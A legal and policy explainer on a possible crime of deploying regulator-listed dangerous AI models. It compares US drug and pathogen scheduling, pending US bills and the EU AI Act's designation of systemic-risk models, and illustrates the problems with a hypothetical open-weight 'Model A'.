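# Making It a Crime to Deploy AI Models That a Regulator Has Listed as Dangerous

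## What it would mean to schedule an AI model

Governments control dangerous drugs and germs partly by listing them. A legislature makes it a crime to produce, sell or possess anything on the list, and an agency decides item by item what goes on it. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 works this way. It has five lists, called schedules, and scheduling a drug means placing it on one of them. Congress wrote the first entries, in the U.S. Code's *Schedules of controlled substances*, and let officials add other drugs after making certain findings about them.

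Scheduling an AI model would apply this arrangement to software. Congress would make it a crime to deploy a listed model, an agency would decide which models to list, and a person who deployed one could go to prison. A listing offence is a crime in which an agency's list determines what is forbidden. A listing is the agency's formal decision that the prohibition covers a named model or a defined class of models.

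No legislature appears to have made it a crime to deploy an AI model that a regulator has listed as dangerous, but the two elements of such a law exist separately. Drug and pathogen statutes already impose prison terms for offences involving items on an agency's list, and governments have begun to single out AI models by name.

### Who decides what

In a listing offence, Congress decides that deploying dangerous models should be a crime and tells the agency what to look for, and the agency decides which models are dangerous. At trial, the prosecution must prove each element of the offence, meaning each fact needed for a conviction, to the jury beyond reasonable doubt. The elements here would be that the accused deployed a model, that the model was on the list at the time, and that the accused had whatever state of mind the statute requires. The model's danger is not an element, so the jury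 would not decide whether the model was harmless, even if the defendant brought experts to testify that it was.

Drug defendants have made that kind of argument. In *United States v. William John Nickles* (1975), a case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, a jury had convicted Nickles of possessing and distributing phencyclidine, or PCP. The drug was then in Schedule III, in a group of substances "having a depressant effect on the central nervous system". Nickles argued that prosecutors therefore had to prove the depressant effect at trial. The court disagreed because Congress had settled the matter when it named the drug. The words about a depressant effect limited only what the Attorney General could add to the group later. Congress itself had listed phencyclidine, so the case is not a perfect match for an agency's listing, but the reasoning applies fairly easily. In a listing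 offence for AI, the word "dangerous" would limit which models the agency could list, and prosecutors would not have to prove at trial that a listed model was dangerous.

The same division of labour lets an agency extend a crime without a new vote in Congress. In 1987, seventeen years after Congress wrote the offence, the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily placed the drug "Euphoria" on Schedule I. While the order was in force, agents found a working laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. The Supreme Court upheld the couple's convictions in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

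A list can also work against the prosecution. In February 2017 William Christopher Gibbs drove to a hospital in Georgia after apparently trying to make ricin, a poison from castor beans, and getting it on himself. Officers found a bottle in his car that tested positive for ricin, and prosecutors charged him with possessing a listed toxin without registration. The House Judiciary Committee's report *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) explains that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had moved its main list to section 73.3 of its regulations, while the criminal statute still pointed to sections 73.4 and 73.5, neither of which mentions ricin. The judge dismissed the indictment because of the outdated reference, although nobody in the case doubted that ricin is deadly. Congress corrected the reference in 2019. A prosecution over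 a listed AI model could fail in the same way if the list gave the wrong version number.

The remaining element is mens rea ("guilty mind"), the state of mind that an offence requires of the accused. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, most ordinary criminal statutes require that a person acted "knowingly", which means aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, even if unaware of the law. Some regulatory crimes, such as export-control offences, may require that the person acted "willfully", which means knowing that the act was unlawful. For a listed model, acting knowingly might mean knowing which model is running on one's server, and acting willfully might mean knowing that the law forbids running it.

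### Models, weights and copies

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, potentially trillions, called the weights. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes weights as purely functional, meaning that they control what a computer does but no human can read them. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model.

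Developers let other people use a model in two main ways. They can keep the weights on their own servers and answer requests that customers send over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API). They can then cut off any or all customers at any time. Or they can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. They then can't stop people from using the copies they have downloaded. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats training, the release of weights and API access as separate points at which a government could step in. A ban on deployment alone would leave it legal to train a dangerous model, and perhaps also to possess its weights. Drug and pathogen laws generally cover possession as well.

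People who have a model's weights often make new models from them. They fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller body of data), compress it to run on cheaper machines, or merge it with another model. Someone without the weights can still collect a model's answers and train a different model to imitate them. All of these are derived models. Drug law has a rough counterpart to these. Nickles possessed phencyclidine hydrochloride, a compound of the drug named in the schedule, and the conviction stood because Congress had written the schedule to cover compounds and mixtures too. A list of AI models would need its own wording to cover anything beyond the exact files the agency examined.

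### Other ways to write the crime

Congress could forbid dangerous models without a list. American pathogen law already contains the main alternatives, all in the U.S. Code's title on *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. "Select agent" in the table is the regulators' term for a pathogen or toxin on the government's list.

| Design | Pathogen offence | What the jury decides | Who can change its reach | AI counterpart |
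|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | Possessing a select agent without registration: up to 5 years in prison | Whether the substance was a listed one | HHS, by regulation | Deploying a listed model |
| Fixed threshold | Possessing smallpox virus, including any derivative with more than 85 percent of its gene sequence: 25 years to life | Whether the sample fits the definition | Congress | Deploying a model trained with more than a set amount of computation |
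| General standard | Possessing a biological agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies: up to 10 years | Whether the purpose justified the possession | Courts and juries, case by case | Deploying an "unreasonably dangerous" model |

A fixed threshold is the easiest to apply. Developers can estimate how many arithmetic operations a training run will take before they start it, so they can tell whether a model will be covered without asking an official. But computation is only a proxy for danger, so a threshold can cover harmless things and miss dangerous ones. The smallpox statute treats a derivative with 86 percent of the sequence as smallpox virus even if it could not make anyone ill. It would miss a dangerous derivative with 84 percent if Congress had not also covered any virus that can cause human smallpox. A computation limit for AI would probably need a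 similar backstop, since a model trained on a stronger one's answers can be capable without an enormous training run of its own.

A general standard describes the danger in the law itself and leaves courts to decide which models meet the description. The clearest AI example is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed in September 2026. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, it would punish developing or deploying superintelligence with up to 20 years in prison. Their definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Developers could not escape such a law by switching to a model that an agency had not yet listed. But it is unclear how broad the range must be or how easy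 the modification, and a developer might not find out until the verdict. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a milder general standard that senators have discussed, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

A list falls somewhere between these. Developers can check it, and officials can use judgement that no single number could capture. The drawback is delay, because deploying even a very dangerous model is not an offence under the list until someone has noticed the danger and gathered evidence, and the agency has written the entry.

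Licensing avoids the delay by prohibiting each model until it is approved. Mark and Scher describe a system of "approval regulation", in which a company must show that a model is safe before training or releasing it. Under a list, every model is lawful until the agency adds it. The two designs can be combined. AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, from a research programme at the University of Cambridge, proposed that a national regulator set and regularly revise thresholds for categories of risk, which is close to listing classes of models. It also proposed making it a crime to train very high-risk models without a licence.

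A list can also allow exceptions. Laboratories may hold select agents if they register, and *AI Model Registries* (2024) explains that registering involves disclosing which agents they will handle, who will have access and what security measures are in place. An AI statute could similarly let licensed researchers keep studying a listed model while forbidding everyone else to run it.

### What exists in December 2026

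Some existing laws attach criminal penalties to lists of dangerous items, and others let regulators designate AI models, but none combines the two. The drug and pathogen lists carry prison terms. The European Commission can designate an AI model as posing systemic risk, but this is an administrative measure that imposes duties and fines on the company behind the model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two named models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by a letter under an export-control statute that carries criminal penalties. This is the closest any government has come to backing a list of AI models with criminal law, but it still fell short. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) recounts that the controls concerned access by foreign nationals and that the department soon lifted them.

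Several bills would give the US government power over particular models. Roll Call describes one that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, and a company that ignored the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Each order would bind one company, whereas a listing offence would bind everyone who had a copy of the model.

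Three more bills had been proposed by early December: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before release. A law that lets the government block a named model would need one more clause to create a listing offence, making it a crime for anyone, not only the developer, to deploy the model after the block.

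### The case of Model A

A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulties. Suppose Congress has passed a statute that bans deploying a listed model and defines deploying as running the model or making it available to others. On 1 March a company releases Model A with open weights and also serves it to customers from its own servers. Over the next three months, 50,000 people download the weights. On 1 June the agency lists Model A.

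By then Model A has four relatives:

- A compressed copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. It behaves almost exactly as Model A does, although the two files differ nearly everywhere.
- A fine-tuned version, which one of the downloaders made by training Model A further on a small collection of documents. Its weights have shifted a little, and so has its behaviour.
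- A model trained on Model A's outputs. Another company collected Model A's answers and taught a separate model to imitate them. It contains none of Model A's weights.
- An unrelated rival, which a third company trained from scratch on its own data. It has the same scores as Model A on the tests that led the agency to act.

The first three owe something to Model A. The rival owes it nothing, yet by the agency's own tests it is just as dangerous.

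On 31 May everyone in this example is within the law. On 1 June the developer can shut down its own service within hours, but it cannot recall the 50,000 downloaded copies and may not know who has them. By then, some of those people will have built products on the model, and others will have forgotten they have the file.

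## How a drug gets onto the US schedules

The agency in the Model A example simply listed the model on 1 June, but a real agency would have to follow a procedure first. US drug officials have used one for more than fifty years. They can list a drug in two main ways. Permanent scheduling takes months or years and requires a second government department to cooperate. Temporary scheduling can take little more than a month, but the listing expires.

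### Permanent scheduling

The Controlled Substances Act gives the Attorney General the power to list drugs, which the Attorney General has delegated to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Under the U.S. Code's *Authority and criteria for classification of substances*, the agency can add a drug to a schedule, move it to another or remove it. It can start the process on its own initiative, at the request of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), or in response to a petition from any interested party. Congress can also list a drug directly by passing a law.

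The DEA begins by asking HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation of the drug and a recommendation on whether to control it. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, do this work. If HHS recommends against control, the DEA cannot list the drug, as the Supreme Court noted in *Touby v. United States* (1991). A recommendation in favour has a weaker effect, and HHS cannot complete a listing itself. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026), a 2024 Justice Department opinion concluded that HHS's recommendation binds the DEA only until formal rulemaking begins, after which the DEA owes it "significant deference". An AI statute could divide the work in the same way, with a technical body testing models and an enforcement agency writing the list.

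The DEA must then consider eight factors, which the Third Circuit listed in *United States v. Touby* (1990), the appeals court's earlier ruling in the same case:

1. the drug's potential for abuse, either in itself or compared with other drugs
2. any evidence of how it acts on the body
3. what else scientists currently know about it
4. how people have abused it in the past and how they abuse it now
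5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious that abuse is
6. any risk to public health
7. how likely it is to cause psychological or physical dependence
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a listed drug, meaning a chemical from which people make that drug

The Act sets no weights or thresholds for these factors, but the DEA must make specific findings before it can put a drug in a given schedule. The table lists those findings and the usual maximum prison term for a first trafficking offence. The term can be longer if someone dies or is seriously hurt, or if the quantity is large enough to trigger a mandatory minimum.

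| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US | Safety or dependence | Example | Usual maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety even under medical supervision | Heroin | 20 years |
| II | High | Yes, perhaps with severe restrictions | Abuse may cause severe dependence | Fentanyl | 20 years |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine | 10 years |
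| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited dependence compared with III | Diazepam (Valium) | 5 years |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited dependence compared with IV | Some codeine cough syrups | 1 year |

Under a literal reading of the findings, a drug with no accepted medical use and only a moderate potential for abuse fits none of the five schedules. The DEA has traditionally put such drugs in Schedule I because the other four require an accepted medical use.

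"Potential for abuse" appears in every row, yet the FDA has never defined it. FDA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they rely on "professional judgment" instead. Bureaucracy Times reports that officials found the lack of a definition a problem when a drug did not resemble anything already listed. Their example was xylazine, a veterinary sedative that dealers now mix into street drugs. The GAO's review of drug scheduling, published in September 2026, also found that the DEA had no written procedures for evaluating or scheduling substances. According to The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026), the auditors warned that these gaps might make future decisions inconsistent. An agency judging whether AI models are "dangerous" would probably face cases like xylazine constantly,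 because new models often have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

After making its findings, the DEA publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments. Interested parties can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who hears evidence within the agency and recommends a decision. The DEA then issues a final rule, which anyone it harms can challenge in a federal court of appeals.

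### From a listing to a prison sentence

Other sections of the Act define the crimes. Section 841 makes it an offence to knowingly or intentionally manufacture, distribute or dispense a "controlled substance" without authorisation, or to possess one with intent to do so. Section 844 covers simple possession, with up to a year in prison for a first offence. A controlled substance is essentially any drug in the five schedules. When the DEA adds a drug to a schedule, both offences apply to it as soon as the rule takes effect.

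A drug's schedule also affects the prison sentence for trafficking it. Moving a drug from Schedule IV to Schedule II raises the usual maximum from five years to twenty. But Congress has set some penalties for particular drugs by name, including several for marijuana that depend on quantity, and those stay the same whichever schedule the drug is in.

A listing offence for AI would not need five levels. But if Congress wanted to punish some deployments more severely than others, it could tie the sentence to the model's level on the list. The agency would then influence the length of prison terms as well as the scope of the crime.

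### Temporary scheduling

Permanently scheduling a drug takes time, and by the early 1980s chemists had learned to exploit the delay. They would slightly alter a listed drug's molecule to make a "designer drug" that had much the same effect but was on no schedule, and they could sell it widely before the government listed it. In 1984 Congress responded by adding section 811(h), which lets the Attorney General temporarily put a drug in Schedule I when this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety".

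Temporary scheduling needs much less groundwork. The DEA has to consider only three of the eight factors: the history and current pattern of abuse, the scope and significance of that abuse, and the risk to public health. It gives 30 days' notice in the Federal Register and does not have to hold a hearing. It must notify HHS and consider any comments HHS makes, but HHS has no veto. The Supreme Court pointed out that the DEA still has to make all the findings for Schedule I, including that the drug has no accepted medical use. The DEA cannot use the procedure for drugs that are already scheduled or that the FDA has approved as medicines.

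A temporary order originally lasted one year, and the DEA could extend it by six months while it worked on a permanent listing. Congress lengthened both periods in 2012. PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §811* gives the current limits as two years and a one-year extension. Nobody can challenge a temporary order directly in court, but a defendant can argue at trial that the order is invalid.

Two features of this procedure would fit AI models badly. First, all three factors mainly concern harm that has already begun. The statute directs officials to look at actual abuse, diversion from legitimate channels, and secret manufacture or distribution. That makes sense for a drug that is already turning up in hospitals and police laboratories. But a model might need an emergency listing because tests show that it could help someone make a weapon, even though nobody has yet used it that way. An AI version of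 the procedure would have to let officials act on test results.

The second is the 30-day notice. When the DEA announces that it plans to list a drug, people can try to make or buy some before the deadline, but making it takes chemicals and skill, and the supply eventually runs out. Anyone can download an open-weight model the same afternoon an agency announces plans to list it. For Model A, a notice on 2 May might well have increased the number of copies in circulation on 1 June.

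### Euphoria

Euphoria (4-methylaminorex), the drug in the Touby case, went through both procedures. In the summer of 1987 the DEA gave notice that it intended to list the drug temporarily. It described Euphoria as a potent new stimulant, made in clandestine laboratories, that could cause seizures, loss of consciousness, respiratory depression and death. The drug was not on the schedules, although its effects closely resembled those of amphetamine. The temporary order followed on 15 October.

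In 1988, as the order's first year was ending, the DEA extended it by six months and proposed a permanent listing. Agents arrested the Toubys at their home in Fair Lawn, New Jersey, on 6 January 1989. The original year had ended almost three months earlier, so the prosecution depended on the extension. A jury convicted them of manufacturing the drug and conspiring to manufacture it. The judge sentenced Daniel Touby to 42 months in prison and Lyrissa Touby to 27 months.

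The extended order could last only until mid-April 1989. The DEA later completed the formal rulemaking and put Euphoria in Schedule I permanently. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in May 1991, more than three and a half years after the temporary order.

Temporary scheduling worked as Congress intended with Euphoria, a single drug whose permanent listing attracted little controversy. It worked less smoothly with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid with many chemical relatives. In February 2018 the DEA issued a temporary order covering fentanyl-related substances as a class. Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026) puts the class at up to 24 million possible chemicals. The DEA could not evaluate them individually before the order ran out, so Congress extended it on 6 February 2020 to May 2021. Congress then extended the order several more times, eventually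 to September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*. In July 2025 Congress put the whole class in Schedule I permanently through the HALT Fentanyl Act.

A temporary order thus stayed in force for more than seven years. The same might happen if an AI agency listed a broad class of models in an emergency and then had to justify the listing model by model.

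### How long it takes, and how often it happens

When Congress created temporary scheduling in 1984, a Senate report estimated that listing a dangerous new drug typically took 6 to 12 months after law enforcement identified it. Some recent listings have taken much longer. The DEA asked HHS to evaluate 4-fluoroamphetamine (4-FA) in September 2019, and HHS replied in March 2021. The DEA (2026) published its rulemaking document on the drug in January 2026, more than six years after the request. The United States had a treaty obligation to control 4-FA, so doubt over whether to control it did not cause the delay. HHS took three years to evaluate xylazine, and the DEA had still not finished its own review by spring 2026.

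These cases may be unusually slow, and two drugs are too few to establish an average. But even the old estimate of 6 to 12 months would be a long time for AI. A developer might replace the model under review with a newer one in that time, and the agency could then list a model that few people still used.

The procedure can go faster when Congress sets a deadline. If the FDA approves a new medicine that has potential for abuse and HHS recommends a schedule for it, the DEA must issue a rule within 90 days. That rule takes effect immediately, and the public comments afterwards. Officials can work from the extensive data that the manufacturer has already given the FDA. The same approach could suit AI models if developers had to hand over safety test results before release.

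According to the GAO, the DEA took scheduling action on 208 substances between 2020 and 2025. The law required an HHS evaluation for 95 of them, and the DEA obtained one every time. The other 113 did not need one, as is the case for any temporary listing. The total comes to about 35 substances a year. Developers and hobbyists release far more new AI models than that each year, many of them small variations on existing ones, so an agency working at the DEA's pace would have to be very selective or list models by class.

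In all 84 cases where the DEA had published a final decision after an HHS evaluation, it followed HHS's recommendation. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a recommendation against control legally bars the DEA from controlling the drug, and the DEA is unlikely to start a long rulemaking that HHS does not support. The record does suggest that the evaluation usually decides the outcome and that the hearing and comments seldom change it.

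### Registration and research

Many listed drugs are also everyday medicines. Hospitals use fentanyl for surgery, but a person who sells it without authorisation can go to prison for decades. The Act uses registration to allow medical use while still punishing unauthorised sale. Anyone who handles a controlled substance must register with the DEA, apart from the "ultimate user", who is typically a patient with a prescription. Registered businesses and professionals must keep the drugs secure and report on what they do with them, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances*, which concerns an opioid found in the kratom plant.

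The *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes a registration requirement that covers health professionals and every business that imports, exports, manufactures or distributes scheduled drugs. Hospital employees can handle these drugs as part of their jobs under the hospital's own registration.

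Schedule I is much stricter than the other schedules. Doctors cannot prescribe these drugs for ordinary treatment, so lawful use is mostly limited to approved research. A scientist needs a registration to study one, and HHS reviews the scientist's qualifications and research plan. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* shows that researchers need approval from their own institution, their state and the federal government before they can begin. Someone who already studies a drug lawfully may have to stop and apply for permission when the DEA moves it into Schedule I.

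Congress and the Biden and Trump administrations have treated the hurdles to Schedule I research as a real obstacle. President Biden signed a law in 2022 to ease marijuana research. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which made the fentanyl listing permanent, also simplified registration for some Schedule I research and let certain scientists work at several sites under one registration. President Trump's December 2025 order on marijuana was titled "Increasing Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research", and officials presented the rescheduling that followed as a way to strengthen research. There is better evidence that the hurdles exist than of how much research they have prevented, since nobody can count the studies that scientists never proposed.

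A drug stays in Schedule I partly because it has no accepted medical use, but Schedule I makes it difficult to do the research needed to establish one. A strict AI list could create a similar problem. If almost nobody could lawfully run a listed model, outside researchers would struggle to show that the agency had overestimated the danger, or that a developer's fix had removed it.

### Moving a drug down: marijuana

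The DEA can move a drug to a less restrictive schedule, or take it off the schedules, through the same kind of rulemaking that put it there. A temporary listing can also expire. But the process can be very slow for a permanently listed drug, as the attempt to reschedule marijuana shows.

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970. In October 2022 President Biden asked officials to review its status, and in August 2023 HHS recommended moving it to Schedule III, as Bureaucracy Times' *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (2026) recounts. The main obstacle was showing that marijuana had a "currently accepted medical use". Officials had long applied a five-part test that resembled the FDA's process for approving medicines. HHS instead used a new two-part test: whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience of using marijuana medically under state programmes,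 and whether there was credible scientific support for at least one medical use.

Marijuana passed the new test but would have failed the old one, according to The Drug Report, which opposes rescheduling. The drug and the statute had not changed, so the outcome depended on how officials interpreted a few words. The DEA preferred a stricter interpretation than HHS did, but the Justice Department overruled the DEA.

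In May 2024 the Justice Department proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Consequences of Rescheduling Marijuana* (2025), the hearing then stalled, and the process was still unfinished on 18 December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Attorney General to complete it quickly. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was immediately moving FDA-approved marijuana products and those sold by businesses under a state medical marijuana licence to Schedule III. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I. Two chemically identical products can therefore be in different schedules because only one came from a licensed business. An AI list could likewise permit a model on an approved company's servers and forbid the same weights elsewhere.

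A new hearing on the rest of marijuana opened on 29 June 2026 and lasted eleven days. On 23 September the GAO published its review of drug scheduling, and six days later the judge, Derek Julius, paused the case to consider whether to admit the review as evidence. *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (Hasse, 2026) points out that the GAO had made no finding about cannabis, and that the three parties who requested the pause all opposed rescheduling. *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that in October the judge refused to reopen the hearing for new testimony but accepted further written arguments.

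By 6 November, both sides had filed their final briefs and were waiting for the judge's decision (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). More than four years had passed since the first request, and presidents from both parties had supported rescheduling, but most marijuana was still in Schedule I.

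## How the European Commission designates AI models

The European Union already has a procedure for classifying individual AI models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The procedure comes from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, runs it through its AI Office. A company whose model is classified this way must do more testing and reporting than other AI companies, but it can still sell the model, and running the model is not a crime.

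The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the AI Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from the abilities of the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, either because the model is widely used or because it could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

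The duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model (or has someone else develop it) and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The provider can be based anywhere and can give the model away free. The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that an employer who buys licences for staff to use a model is not a provider and does not have to check whether the model complies. Most people who downloaded Model A would likewise have no duties under this part of the Act.

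### Two ways into the category

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways a model can enter the category. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words), and then by six. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens is just above the threshold.

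Under the second route, the Commission can designate a model by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, whatever the size of its training run. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes these individual decisions as a complement to the threshold.

The threshold alone can miss capable models because of how the Commission counts computation. According to the Commission, a company that trains a model on answers collected from a stronger model must count the computation used to generate those answers, unless the data is publicly accessible. It does not have to count the computation used to train the stronger model. The third relative of Model A, which learned by imitation, could therefore be nearly as capable as Model A and still be below the threshold. The Commission would have to designate it for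 the same rules to apply.

The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the category. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. Under the panel's rules, a simple majority of the panel must support it, according to Springlex's unofficial copy, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

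The panel has no veto like the one HHS has over permanent drug listings. The Commission can designate a model the panel has never discussed, and it can ignore the panel's alerts.

### What the Commission looks at

Annex XIII of the Act contains seven criteria for designation. They appear in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, a law firm's copy of the annex:

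- (a) the number of parameters, which are essentially the model's weights
- (b) the quality or size of the training data
- (c) the amount of computation used in training, or a stand-in for it such as the estimated cost, time or energy
- (d) the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- (e) its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how well it learns new tasks, how autonomously it can act and what tools it has access to
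- (f) its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- (g) the number of registered end-users

The first three criteria concern the model's size, the next two what it can do, and the last two how many people use it. The Act does not weight them and calls for an overall assessment, much as US law does with the eight factors for drugs. But Annex XIII does not require evidence that anyone has misused the model or been harmed by it, so the Commission could designate a model on test results alone.

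The criteria on reach would be harder to carry over into a criminal law. A fault in a model that thousands of businesses depend on would spread widely, so it makes sense to ask more of the company behind it. But it would be strange to imprison someone for deploying a model listed mainly because it was popular. A legislature borrowing from Annex XIII would probably want to keep the criteria on capability and drop those on reach.

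### Notification and rebuttal

Most of the procedure concerns models that pass the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing it, or of learning that the model will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total computation before the main training run starts, so a provider may have to notify it before the model exists. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and for an explanation of how the provider reached it.

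A provider that thinks its model does not belong in the category can send arguments with the notification. It has the burden of proof, and its arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. Under the guidelines, it should include benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished, and is strongly advised to add details such as the model's architecture and training methods. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold. A company with mediocre test results would have a reasonable case if it had used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, but if it had used twenty times as many, it would need to explain why the extra computation had not produced better results.

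The Commission judges whether a model has "high-impact capabilities" by comparing it with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and it expects that standard to rise. This suits a category meant for the leading companies, but it would suit a list of dangerous models less well, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is no safer after a better model comes out.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft of the decision, let it respond and give it access to the file, while protecting other companies' secrets. The guidelines describe this procedure only for rejected arguments, but they base it on Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives people the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual decision against them. A provider facing designation would presumably have the same right.

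If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the category as soon as the provider hears of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

### When the duties begin

The two routes lead to the same duties, but the duties start at different times. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission can designate a model even if its provider failed to give the required notification.

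| Route | When the duties begin | Special procedure for objecting |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies the Commission | When the model meets the capability condition, even if the provider disputes the classification | Arguments sent with the notification |
| The provider fails to notify and the Commission designates the model | When the model met the capability condition, which is before the designation | None |
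| The Commission designates the model under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | Request for reassessment after six months |

In the second case, the provider's duties began before the Commission made any decision about the model. The provider could have worked out that its model was above the public threshold, which makes the early start less unfair. With an Annex XIII designation, the provider could not have known the result in advance, and its duties start only when it learns of the decision. A listing offence would have to work more like the third row, with nothing forbidden before the listing.

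A provider must wait six months after an Annex XIII designation before asking for reassessment. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must consider the request but does not have to reassess the model.

Because a provider must give new reasons, reassessment is for models whose situation has changed, for instance because they have lost most of their users or newer models are far more capable. A provider that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start would instead have to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months.

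### Why safeguards do not take a model out

A company cannot keep its model out of the category by showing that the model refuses dangerous requests or that the company monitors how customers use it, even if these safeguards work. The Commission reasons in its guidelines that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continuously assess and reduce. The provider can count the safeguards towards that duty. In its published answers, the Commission describes a model with good safeguards as presenting an "acceptable" systemic risk.

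If safeguards counted in deciding whether a model belongs in the category, a provider could use them to get out of it, and would then no longer have a legal duty under these provisions to maintain or test them. Safeguards can also fail or be removed, since users find ways around refusals and anyone with a model's weights can train the refusals away. Similarly, under US drug law, fentanyl is still in Schedule II when it is locked in a hospital cabinet.

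The Commission can be strict because designation gives a provider extra work but does not stop it from selling the model. The same rule would be much harsher in a criminal law that banned every listed model. A company that had spent a year making its model safe would still be unable to deploy it, so it would have less reason to do that work. A listing offence that ignored safeguards would therefore need some other way to permit careful use, such as a registration system like the one for drugs.

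### What a provider has to do

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the additional duties. Providers must test the model by recognised methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and misuse. Many providers will follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, but they can use other adequate means.

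Open-source providers also lose some exemptions once their model is in the systemic-risk category. They then have to prepare certain technical documents and, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

None of these duties prevents a company from releasing a model or a customer from using it. The Commission's power to take a model off the market comes from a different part of the Act.

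### Fines and restrictions

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which contains the procedures, that access can include the weights, the source code and whatever the company's employees can use. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do.

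According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may then request that a provider meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk found by an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that fails to comply. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

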